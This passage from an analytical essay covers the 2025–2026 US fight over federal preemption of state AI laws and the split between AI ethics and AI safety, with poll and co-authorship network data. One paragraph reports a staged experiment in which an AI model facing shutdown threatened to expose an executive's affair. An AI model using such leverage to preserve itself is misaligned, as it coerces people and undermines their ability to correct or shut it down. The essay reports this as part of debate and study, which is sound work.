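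The last obstacle was a compromise between Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main defender, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. It cut the ban to five years and exempted some laws, including child safety laws, as long as they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The groups that wrote on 30 June argued that this condition meant the exemption would protect almost nothing, because a law written to deal with AI burdens AI by design. Their example was Tennessee's own ELVIS Act, which protects performers from AI imitations.

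Woolf reports that Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and others contacted Blackburn's office in outrage that night, and the deal collapsed. Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, then proposed the amendment that removed the moratorium. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a bipartisan lobby group, recalled that at about one in the morning "everyone sort of realised that the votes weren't there". The 99 votes therefore include senators who would have kept the moratorium if it had seemed likely to pass.

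The Republican rebels were probably decisive, because nobody else could supply the missing votes. The letters still gave those Republicans a detailed argument, and the letter of 30 June was aimed at the senator who changed her mind. But it went out only hours before the vote, while governors and talk-show hosts were pressing the same point, and there is no record that would let us separate its effect from theirs.

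Attorneys general also deserve some credit. The May signatories had cited attorneys general from seven states, including Republican Texas and Alabama, as wanting to enforce their own laws against AI companies. They had an institutional interest in opposing the ban, which would have taken cases away from them, and that interest did not come from either research field.

The right's reasons for opposing the moratorium overlap only partly with those of AI ethics and AI safety. Mitchell (2026), in *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*, describes populists who fear for jobs, a pro-family movement and national security hawks worried about China. Joe Allen, a writer who works with Bannon, called building a mind greater than the human one "among the most blasphemous endeavors". AI safety campaigners can find common ground with him, since they also think that nobody should build such a mind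 carelessly. Campaigners against discrimination in hiring or lending have no equivalent ally on the right, where many people regard such concerns as the ideology that Trump promised to remove.

Peyton Hornberger of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety advocacy group, told Woolf that AI sceptics have two kinds of worry, "acute harms" and existential threats. Her examples of acute harm were chatbots that exploit children or worsen mental illness, so her statement is weaker evidence of a merger between the two fields than it sounds. A safety group looking for conservative allies can treat child protection as if it covered all present harms, and so leave out racial bias without anyone deciding to.

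### The second attempt and the December order

Republicans revived the proposed ban on state AI laws within months, trying in November 2025 to attach it to the annual defence bill. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, found the party openly split. Greene opposed the ban again, as did Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, which had signed the June letter. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, blamed the attempt on the AI industry's hold on the White House.

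Demand Progress organised another letter, which more than 250 organisations signed. Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025) repeats the May passage, which runs from rents and civil rights to cyberattacks and biological weapons. The announcement names signatories such as Mozilla, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Friends of the Earth. None of these three belongs to either field, so the larger total is evidence of broader opposition, not of a closer tie between ethics and safety. The text of the defence bill that Congress published on 7 December did not include the ban.

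Trump signed Executive Order 14365 four days later. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, as EPIC's executive director, Alan Butler, pointed out within days, so the order relies on pressure. Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of their federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Hawley and Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, objected publicly. Americans for Prosperity, a free-market group, organised a coalition in favour of federal preemption. In January 2026 it sent Congress *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations*, which argued for a temporary federal standard while lawmakers wrote a lasting one.

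In 2026 the administration put pressure on state AI measures from both fields. In February White House officials told Utah's Senate leader that they were "categorically opposed" to a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes it as a frontier-safety measure that would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A House committee had passed the bill without dissent, but it died in the state Senate. Meanwhile, the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act. Before any court ruled, Colorado replaced the law with one based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the change removed many of the safety and testing requirements. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would override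 laws like Colorado's where they conflict.

These cases are better evidence than Vance's speech or NIST's vocabulary that the two fields faced the same opponent. The administration pressured a conservative state over catastrophic risk and a liberal state over discrimination, and both states backed down.

### The Obernolte-Trahan bill

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which strained the alliance in a new way. The bill would have pre-empted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws about how people use or deploy AI. In exchange, the largest developers would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing over a billion dollars of damage. The plans would have had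 to cover models that circumvent human oversight, and violations could have cost up to a million dollars a day.

The 2025 moratorium had offered neither side anything. This draft offered safety groups a federal version of the laws they wanted, while civil rights groups would have kept state laws on the use of AI and gained little. If the alliance had depended only on the breadth of the moratorium, this draft should have weakened it.

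Some of the alliance survived. On 18 June, Demand Progress and more than 130 groups asked Congress to reject the draft Great American AI Act. Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026) criticizes the distinction between developing a model and deploying it, because developers can prevent dangerous behaviour only through the way they train the model. It argues that if a state forbids a company's model to explain how to build a bioweapon, the company can comply only by changing how it develops the model, and can then claim that federal law protects it from the rule. The letter applies the same reasoning to models that produce images of child abuse and to an algorithm that denies loans on the basis of race.

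This letter goes further than those of 2025, which only listed the two kinds of harm together. The signatories used a point familiar from AI safety, that behaviour comes from training, to support a conclusion about civil rights law, and cited the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in support. Of the letters, it comes closest to what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mean by bridging.

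The argument is stronger for bioweapons than for loans. A state can punish a bank for using a discriminatory algorithm without regulating whoever built it, and *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) notes that the draft left generally applicable civil rights laws in place. The signatories answered that a developer could still claim in court that a rule on lending software amounts to a rule on development, and that a state attorney general with a small budget might decide against years of litigation. They cited a California bill to keep certain AI systems away from children. Critics of the bill had complained that it would force companies to change how they train models. The signatories' case depends on a prediction about lawsuits, which is plausible given that xAI had already sued over Colorado's AI Act.

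But the list had changed. The table lists the main groups from each side alongside the letters, including the Leadership Conference's own letter of June 2025.

| Organisation | Side | 19 May 2025 | Civil rights letter, June 2025 | 25 June 2025 | 30 June 2025 | 18 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIR | Equity | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Data & Society | Equity | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
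| AI Now Institute | Equity | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| EPIC | Equity | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Leadership Conference | Equity | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| NAACP | Equity | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Encode AI | Safety | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| ARI | Safety | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Future of Life Institute | Safety | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Alliance for Secure AI | Safety | No | No | No | No | Yes |

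Only Data & Society signed all four of the general letters. No safety group in the table signed in both years, and of the equity groups that had signed in May 2025, DAIR, EPIC and the Leadership Conference had also dropped out. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, and the Alliance for Secure AI were new signatories. The coalition kept its organiser and its argument but lost most of the organisations that had made it a meeting of two fields.

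ARI still opposed pre-emption. Its president, Brad Carson, called it a "generational mistake", and the group paid for advertisements in Trahan's home state. ARI also published a letter of 16 June in which 203 state lawmakers from 42 states objected that the draft would override laws against AI that "discriminates against workers or homebuyers" (ARI 2026). Although the lawmakers wrote the letter, a safety-side group thus published an equity argument when it could have discussed only catastrophic risk.

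The sponsors reworked the safety part of the draft over seven weeks and introduced it in late July as the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about risk, outside audits and incident reporting. State laws on children, the use of AI and government purchasing would survive. Several safety-side groups then softened their positions. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, called the bill "meaningfully better", and *What They’re Saying*, a release from Lori Trahan's office, also quotes praise from Secure AI Now and an institute that works on AI auditing. It quotes nobody from a civil rights organisation. Trahan's staff chose whom to quote, so this doesn't show that every civil rights group disliked the bill, but they would probably have included such an endorsement if they had one.

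Supporters and critics of the bill did not divide neatly into AI ethics and AI safety. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had signed the letters of May and June 2025, opposed the draft and then backed the narrower bill, as Lori Trahan's office announced in *ICYMI*. ARI stayed critical. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson complained that pre-emption would begin at once while the new private auditing system would take years to build, and that pre-emption now had no end date. He added that careless drafting might extend pre-emption to laws protecting patients and consumers. He was therefore still defending laws against present harms after the sponsors had met some of his demands on catastrophic risk.

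The November elections changed the argument more than any letter had. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress and that Trahan began to revise the bill so that it would pre-empt only state laws weaker than the federal one. The signatories of June 2026 had asked for this arrangement, which lawyers call a floor. Obernolte had not agreed to the change by 1 December. It is also unsettled how a court would decide which of two laws protects people more if one required stricter audits and the other faster reports.

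On the same day, Fiefia, Butler and Matt Schruers, the head of the trade group that had counted the state bills, debated pre-emption in Washington. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia wanted Congress to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and states to remain responsible for children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections, and Schruers wanted one rule that companies could follow everywhere. None of them was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. State laws stand for now, but the Justice Department's task force can still challenge them in court.

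## The case that they grew apart: the charges each side makes

A group could sign a letter defending state AI laws without changing its mind about the other field, and some of the best-known people in both fields did not change their minds. In late April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on the existential threat of AI with Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. A week later, in the podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender and Hanna (2026) played clips from the panel and ridiculed nearly all of them. Emily Bender co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, and Alex Hanna is DAIR's director of research. Their guest, Nathalie Maréchal of Northeastern University, said that progressives who wanted to ally with effective altruists had fallen for the idea that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. Meanwhile, writers on AI safety were warning their readers against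 alliances with the left.

### Blame for the backlash itself

Very few people in either field have publicly blamed the other for what officials did in 2025. Safety writers came close during the Paris summit that February. In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, attacked the leaked text of the summit's statement for covering market concentration, jobs and linguistic diversity but leaving out catastrophic risks. He quoted Daniel Eth, who thought the United States should refuse to sign if the statement dropped weapons and loss of control "to instead focus on DEI stuff". Eth was using the administration's term for much of AI ethics, in the same week that Vance complained of social agendas. But he didn't claim that ethics researchers had caused the attack on safety.

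Max Winga came closer to blaming AI ethics in 2026 on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety people argue with each other. He thought that too much effort had gone into stopping AI systems from "saying bad words", which has almost nothing to do with controlling a superintelligent machine, and that technical safety research was now suffering as a result. To him, the Pentagon's attack on Anthropic as "woke" was a symptom of experts straying into partisan politics. But companies write the rules for their own chatbots, so he was blaming something close to AI ethics rather than the field itself. His complaint also doesn't fit the Pentagon dispute well, because Anthropic's refusals over surveillance and weapons had nothing to do with bad words.

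On the other side, Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wrote in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris Good Riddance* that he was glad to lose the "AI safety" framing. But he wanted governments to keep testing institutes "under whatever name" and told readers to watch whether the American one survived. The AI Now Institute directed its criticism at the government, joining EPIC, the Writers Guild of America East and others in calling for a People's Action Plan to counter the Trump administration's proposals.

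What people in the two fields did say about each other after 2025 mostly continues the older quarrel, with new examples.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Legislators have limited time and funders have limited money. The argument is that a story about the end of the world is more gripping than one about tenant-screening software, so it gets more attention, and the people AI already harms get less. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the whole divide as a struggle over these scarce resources. *Nature* made the argument in a 2023 editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* later answered. Hanna repeated it in May 2026, saying that policymaking on existential risk was "taking all the other oxygen out of the room". Her example was SB 1047, a California bill on the most advanced models, which the governor vetoed in 2024. She said it had foreclosed policy on discrimination, labour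 protections, copyright and data transparency.

Hanna didn't name any California bills that died because legislators were busy with SB 1047, and the claim can't be established without them. Colorado passed its broad law on AI and discrimination the same year, but that doesn't show how California's legislature would have spent its time without SB 1047. Bender pointed to the Senate's nine AI Insight Forums, one of which dealt entirely with existential risk. That is a lot for a danger she considers imaginary, but the other eight had room for other subjects.

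Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested a different part of the argument, the claim that frightening people about extinction makes them care less about present harms. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples by ideology and gender, let nobody take part twice, and registered their 69 hypotheses beforehand.

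One group of participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about existential threats from AI. A second group read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be. If warnings of extinction distract people from immediate harms, those who read them should have rated those harms lower.

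The table gives the estimated effect of reading the existential headlines. The last column is the probability, adjusted for the number of hypotheses, of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| The same | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
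| The same | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| The same | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| The same | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| The same | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| The same | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. Only one of the seven estimates for immediate harm suggests that they distracted people from it, a drop of 0.42 points in Study 2. Its p-value is just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, and the estimate in the larger Study 3 was slightly positive. Participants in Study 3 also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. Hoes and Gilardi write that they found no consistent evidence of distraction,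 which is a more careful claim than their title.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, written from the safety side, went further and concluded that the distraction claim "simply is not true". On this view, people who become worried about one danger of AI are usually readier to worry about others. The rise of 0.18 in Study 1 supports this a little, but the evidence was much weaker in Study 3. Its writer was offended that Hoes had summarised existential risk on social media as "sci-fi doom", and took this as a sign that any bias she had was against the safety side.

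The experiments cannot settle Hanna's complaint, because participants did not have to choose between the two concerns. They could rate both dangers eight out of ten, but a foundation can't spend the same million dollars on the control problem and on auditing hiring software, and a Senate committee can hold only so many hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, similarly concludes that the finding counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether funding, expertise and regulators' attention are diverted. The participants also read their headlines before the backlash began, so the results can't show whether the backlash changed anything.

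### Does it serve the companies?

Bender and Hanna also complain that warnings of extinction flatter the industry. A company that says its product could end the world implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful, which may please investors. The warnings also shift blame to the machine. Maréchal contrasted this with the debate about nuclear weapons, in which everybody understands that humans decide how many bombs to build and whether to use them. Talk of superintelligence, she said, puts "all the agency" in an invented future being and overlooks the people who build AI, deploy it and profit from it. Hanna added that the decisions that matter are made by the officials and managers who connect AI to critical systems.

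Some AI safety researchers admit that the field's relationship with AI companies looks bad. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes answers from an earlier survey that asked 17 prominent safety experts about their community's mistakes. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI models can do, asked what people would think if the three biggest oil companies had all been founded by people terrified of climate change. Richard Ngo, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, said that outsiders could hardly know how far to trust motives that "tend to lead to the same outcomes as deliberate power-seeking".

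A warning can benefit a company and still be correct, and many of the people now giving it are trying to stop the companies. In March 2026 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco to demand an end to the AI race. Sanders told his panel that the richest people in the world were building "a runaway train with no brakes". A network of pro-AI political committees backed by venture capitalists and AI executives has reported raising more than $75 million. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has dismissed attempts to spread fear of extinction as "propaganda", which would be odd if that fear were simply good for business. Bender thought that attacking the companies was part of the trick, and perhaps how Tegmark's fellow panellist David Krueger had won Sanders over. But if praising the companies and attacking them both count as helping them, it is hard to see what could disprove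 the charge. The charge is more convincing against chief executives who sign warnings and keep building AI than against campaigners who want to close their laboratories.

### Does the turn to security help the military?

The newest ethics-side argument concerns weapons. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) set it out in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, which the AI Now Institute published in April, two months after Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

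The argument begins with nuclear engineering. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, devised early methods for deciding how safe a reactor must be. He distinguished the amount of risk a society will tolerate from the threshold above which somebody must act. Engineers can estimate how often a reactor will fail and how many people it would kill. Starr thought that in a democracy their job ends there, and the public's representatives decide how much risk is acceptable. People also care about how harm is distributed. A year of disability for one person adds up to the same number of days as one day for each of 365 people, but many people think the first is worse. Starr believed that autocracies and armies tend to ignore this and consider only the total.

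No public body has set thresholds of this sort for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have therefore set their own, using an arms race with China and speculation about extinction to justify them. A targeting system that sometimes picks the wrong building can look acceptable if the alternative is losing to China. They also accuse the field of "safety revisionism", which means taking terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from established engineering and defining them more loosely. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.) They say the military then adopts models that its older standards would reject, which endangers soldiers and civilians and gives adversaries weaknesses to exploit.

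Their account fits what governments did later in 2025, when officials kept national-security testing and dropped fairness. It is less fair to safety researchers, many of whom fear an arms race. In March 2025 Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy from the safety side, published "The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation". His newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, introduces the piece with the claim that AI's move into national security is not a foregone conclusion. A month later Khlaaf and Myers West used "self-fulfilling prophecy" in their subtitle. Officials also had their own reasons to want military AI and would probably have wanted it even if no one had warned about extinction.

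Khlaaf and Myers West want AI developers to meet the standards that nuclear and defence engineers already meet, which are stricter than much of what companies now promise. Despite the charge, the AI Now Institute signed the letter of June 2026 alongside the Alliance for Secure AI.

### Did association with ethics make "safety" a partisan word?

Six days after Vance spoke in Paris, Leicht argued in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* that the safety movement's methods were obsolete. In 2023, he recalls, politicians knew they didn't understand AI and welcomed experts who could explain it. The experts included their warnings in the explanation, and they could talk to conservatives about national security and to liberals about reining in big technology companies. By 2025 politicians had opinions, and many Republicans remembered safety as something the Biden administration had wanted. An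 aide could find out in one search which side an expert had taken over SB 1047. Leicht wrote that safety was "Dem-coded enough to suffer political retaliation", but that Democrats did not care about it enough to defend it.

Leicht did not think a new name would help, because opponents would recognise the same people making the same demands. He thought safety groups would have to give something up, and advised them against supporting broad state AI bills or joining environmentalists against data centres, since opponents would blame the safety movement for whatever went wrong. He suggested the movement might even consider "distancing itself from the kind of legislation it often gets lumped in with". He doesn't name discrimination laws here, but many of them were in broad state AI bills.

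*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, a LessWrong essay, applies similar advice to individuals. In its example, an astronomer who has found an asteroid that may hit the Earth makes people doubt her warning by spending her evenings posting about zoning reform. The writer thinks climate campaigners lost conservatives partly by taking up every other cause of the left. The writer therefore advises safety people to argue publicly about treaties and control of computing power, which they can't avoid, and to keep quiet about immigration or feminism.

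The diagnosis has some merit. Dossier's *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is About Thought Control, Not Runaway Superintelligence* describes Anthropic's safeguards as "an incredibly sophisticated content moderation system", which is the confusion Winga complained about. But Leicht blames the safety movement's association with Democrats and technology regulation, and he hardly mentions fairness researchers. The movement had its own reasons for supporting SB 1047, a bill about advanced models, and would have acquired much of its reputation without any contact with people from FAccT.

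Later events have weakened the case for his advice against cross-cutting coalitions. Within months, safety groups joined the coalition against the moratorium and got the result they wanted. He had warned about a lasting cost to credibility, which one victory can't disprove. However, Republicans such as Hawley kept listening to warnings about advanced AI, and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act kept negotiating with safety groups. In the comments on the LessWrong essay, one reader argued that keeping away from the left had done the real damage, because safety-minded people without a left-wing suspicion of business had gone to work for AI companies and helped start the race they feared.

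### Do ethics scholars underrate AI?

Dan Kagan-Kans makes the most detailed version of this charge in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*. Bender argues that training a system only on the form of language "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". Kagan-Kans says left-wing magazines have turned this into the claim that AI is "spicy autocomplete", a con that will end when investors lose patience. If that were true, the left could wait for the crash, and nobody would need to prepare for powerful AI.

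Kagan-Kans accepts that models predict words but thinks the conclusion doesn't follow. Carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04 per cent of the atmosphere, yet it warms the planet because of how its molecules absorb heat. Likewise, predicting words well across trillions of examples may force a model to build some representation of the world the words describe. Developers now also train models to work through problems step by step. He complains that Bender's use of "in principle" means no improvement in the models could count against her argument.

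The podcast contains a good example of the disagreement. Tegmark told Sanders about an experiment in which an AI system learned it would be shut down, found evidence of an executive's affair and threatened to expose him. Bender replied that Anthropic had engaged its model Claude in interactive fiction and got back words matching that story. Both descriptions can be true, since the situation was staged and the model did write the threat. For Bender, the threat has no more meaning than a line in a novel. A safety researcher would reply that a program with access to a real email account could send the same words to a real person, and that it would not matter to the recipient whether the program understood them. The podcast describes AI agents as text generators attached to other software, which leaves this possibility open.

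Bender and Hanna have a stronger case on measurement. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had cited the rise in scores on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, from 2 per cent in 2023 to 93.9 per cent. Hanna objected that success on the test does not establish success at real work, and Bender objected that outsiders can't tell whether the answers were in the training data. OpenAI had already conceded much of this in February 2026, when it reported that leading models had seen some of the problems in a widely used version of the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. But flaws in the test don't show that the systems are weak. Hanna also dismissed as "bullshit" the claim that leading companies use AI to write almost all their code. A month later, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put Claude's share of the company's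 merged code at more than 80 per cent. That is the company's own count, and merged code isn't necessarily good code, but a system that merely finishes sentences could not have written that much of it.

The charge is also aimed at a fairly narrow group. Kagan-Kans writes mainly about magazines, social media and a few well-known critics, and a researcher who audits hiring software may have no view on whether a chatbot understands English. Some people on the left partly agree with him. Catherine Bracy, a progressive, took up his argument in *The Critics are Right*, writing that progressives should be able to lead the politics of AI but "need to get our story straight". A rebuttal, *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*, also circulated.

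Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on the future of AI at Cambridge, told Transformer that people regularly call him a useful idiot for big technology companies. He said one reason academics are more sceptical of rapid progress than the field as a whole is that people who expect it have tended to move to industry, where the computing power is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh worry that newcomers who encounter such hostility before they hear the arguments may decide to work on something else.

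### Do alliances built on vague words fail?

"Stop the AI companies" can mean preventing extinction, saving jobs or keeping a data centre out of the neighbourhood. The ambiguity helps while none of the slogan's supporters has power, because each can read their own demand into it. When one group gains influence, it writes the law, and the others may discover that they campaigned for something they didn't want. Some safety people call this a conflationary alliance, one that holds together only because its members conflate different meanings of a word.

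Leicht fears that a popular movement would turn AI safety into an "omnicause" from which legislators eventually drop existential risk. His example, as summarised in the reply *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, is that populists might win a pause in AI development that applied to only one country, without export controls or limits on what companies use internally. Leicht thinks this would be worse than no pause, presumably because it would slow one country's developers without removing the danger. In spring 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced an AI Data Center Moratorium Act. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* judged that the populist moment was not working out as traditional safety people had hoped.

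On 28 February 2026, Pause AI held a protest in Britain with Pull the Plug, a left-leaning group. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* reports that Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears that AI could cause human extinction, attended and found most of the speeches "frankly dumb" and the mood "generic lefty anti-big-tech". He supported alliances between groups with shared interests, but he did not feel that the other group was cooperating with him. The same article reports that AI risk groups and Sanders's supporters sometimes back rival candidates in Democratic primaries.

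Maréchal makes a similar objection from the ethics side. Colleagues in progressive non-profits tell her to "make common cause" with the safety camp and guide it towards discrimination and poverty, because they think the same policies would reduce both kinds of risk. She answered that this was impossible because existential risk is "made up", so promising to reduce it would mean lying to get a civil rights law. Her objection is stronger than Leicht's because she denies that one of the problems exists, while he only doubts the partners' priorities. By her own account, though, the people around her in Washington mostly disagree.

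Supporters of a broad coalition think safety groups have no alternative. Alex McCoy, who runs left-wing outreach for the campaign group Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will act on AI whatever safety experts do, and that the constituencies that turn up will shape the law. John Sherman, who campaigns about extinction, wants to approach people through their worries about children and data centres: "we have to take side roads to get to the destination." A LessWrong reader called the failure to ally with the left one of the community's biggest missed chances. Another replied that the left would be a strange partner for people who think AI may work too well, because much of the left doesn't believe AI works.

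Polling gives the coalition-builders some support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that public concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, and that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting mobilisation. In a poll by the Seismic Foundation, where two of them work, existential risk ranked last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. Seismic was involved in both studies, so they are not independent evidence. Neither result counts against Leicht's argument, which grants that the other worries are more popular and predicts that legislators will act on those alone.

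So far, the FRONTIER Act has reversed the roles in his theory. The safety groups won influence over the bill before their civil rights partners did, and Encode then praised it. Leicht had called the choice complicated in discussing the earlier draft in *The Flood*, because the states' own safety laws were strong and a better bargain might come later. A civil rights group could reasonably conclude from these events that it had been the one in the vague alliance.

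## The case that research stayed as it was: evidence from publications

Few researchers in either field have attacked the other in a podcast or an essay, but most write papers, which show who works with whom and on what. Studies of thousands of these papers have found that the two fields mostly work separately but share more subjects and people than their public quarrel suggests. This was already true before 2025, and the studies' data end too early to show what the backlash changed.

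### How Roytburg and Miller sorted the papers

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four cover machine learning in general and five cover language processing. The other three are FAccT, AIES and a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning.

Roytburg and Miller drew up 114 keywords for safety, such as "reward hacking" and "loss of control", and 102 for ethics, such as "predictive policing" and "disparate impact", and kept any paper that used at least one. In a trial on 225 papers they had labelled by hand, the keywords found 91 per cent of the safety papers and 80 per cent of the ethics papers, but also let in many irrelevant ones. They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge whether each paper was mainly about one of the fields, which cut 11,831 papers to 6,442. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions;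 one agreed with 109 and the other with 113.

Roytburg and Miller then scored each paper by dividing the number of safety keywords it used by the number of keywords it used from both lists. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. They classed papers scoring 1 as safety, papers scoring 0 as ethics and the rest as mixed, which gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed papers. They scored authors in the same way, using all the papers each had written. They then built a network linking people who had written a paper together, excluding anyone with only one paper. The network contained 4,564 people.

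### What 83.1 per cent means

Homophily is the share of links that join members of the same group. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe work on safety, and Dev and Ella work on ethics. The three safety researchers have all written papers with one another, Dev has written one with Ella, and Chloe has written one with Dev. Four of these five links join people in the same field, so homophily is 80 per cent.

The share of internal links looks lower for each field separately than for both combined. Safety researchers have four links, three of them internal (75 per cent), and ethics researchers have two, one of them internal (50 per cent). The link between Chloe and Dev crosses the two fields, so it is counted in both fields' figures but only once in the total.

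Five people make ten possible pairs, and in four of those pairs both people work in the same field. If the five links had fallen at random, homophily would have been 40 per cent on average, compared with the 80 per cent observed.

Roytburg and Miller found homophily of 83.1 per cent overall, 73.5 per cent for safety and 68.2 per cent for ethics. They compared the real network with two sets of a thousand random ones. In the first set they kept the links but shuffled the safety and ethics labels, and in the second they kept each author's number of links but changed whom the links led to. Homophily was higher in the real network than in almost all the random ones. Judging by their percentages, random mixing between two groups of these sizes would give about 50 per cent, so researchers prefer to write with people from their own field.

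Roytburg and Miller's labelling of authors probably exaggerates this preference. When two people write a paper together, its keywords count towards both their labels, so co-authors tend to get the same label whatever else they work on. The comparison with chance can't correct for this, because shuffling the labels removes the connection between co-authorship and labels.

The larger problem is that 51.0 per cent of the 4,564 authors were mixed, while only 27.0 per cent were purely safety and 22.0 per cent purely ethics. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1 per cent as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". This can't be right, because a purely safety author and a purely ethics author can never have written a paper together. The paper's keywords would have made at least one of them mixed, so a network of pure authors would have homophily of 100 per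 cent. The links between the fields must therefore involve mixed authors whom Roytburg and Miller assigned to one side, and they don't explain how they chose the side in their account of the method.

A picture of two closed camps thus depends on assigning a side to half the people in it. But it is easy to count as "mixed". The safety list includes ordinary words such as "testing" and "validation", and both lists include a form of "transparency", so one stray word could put a specialist in the mixed group. Papers are a better guide than authors here, and fewer than one in ten papers contained words from both lists.

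### Is it a schism?

Roytburg and Miller call the divide a "schism" and a structural reality. Their best evidence, after homophily, is the distance between researchers in the co-authorship network. If Ana has written with Ben and Ben has written with Dev, Ana is two steps from Dev. Only 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were within five steps, against 21.5 per cent when the labels were assigned at random. The shortfall is real, but it is about a fifth of the connections expected by chance.

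The version of the study with appendices also gives the figures for pairs within each field.

| Within | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within five co-authorship steps, an ethics author was more likely to reach a safety author than another ethics author. This may be because AI ethics draws on law, philosophy and social science as well as computer science, so its researchers have fewer co-authors in common. At seven steps, Roytburg and Miller no longer found a statistically significant gap between cross-field pairs and the within-field average.

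Their most alarming claim is that the two fields depend on a handful of people to connect them. They found the shortest chain of co-authors linking each safety author to each ethics author, then counted how many of these chains ran through the best-connected people.

| Share of chains between the fields that pass through | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
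| The top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| The top 5%, after removing the 100 best-connected authors | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |

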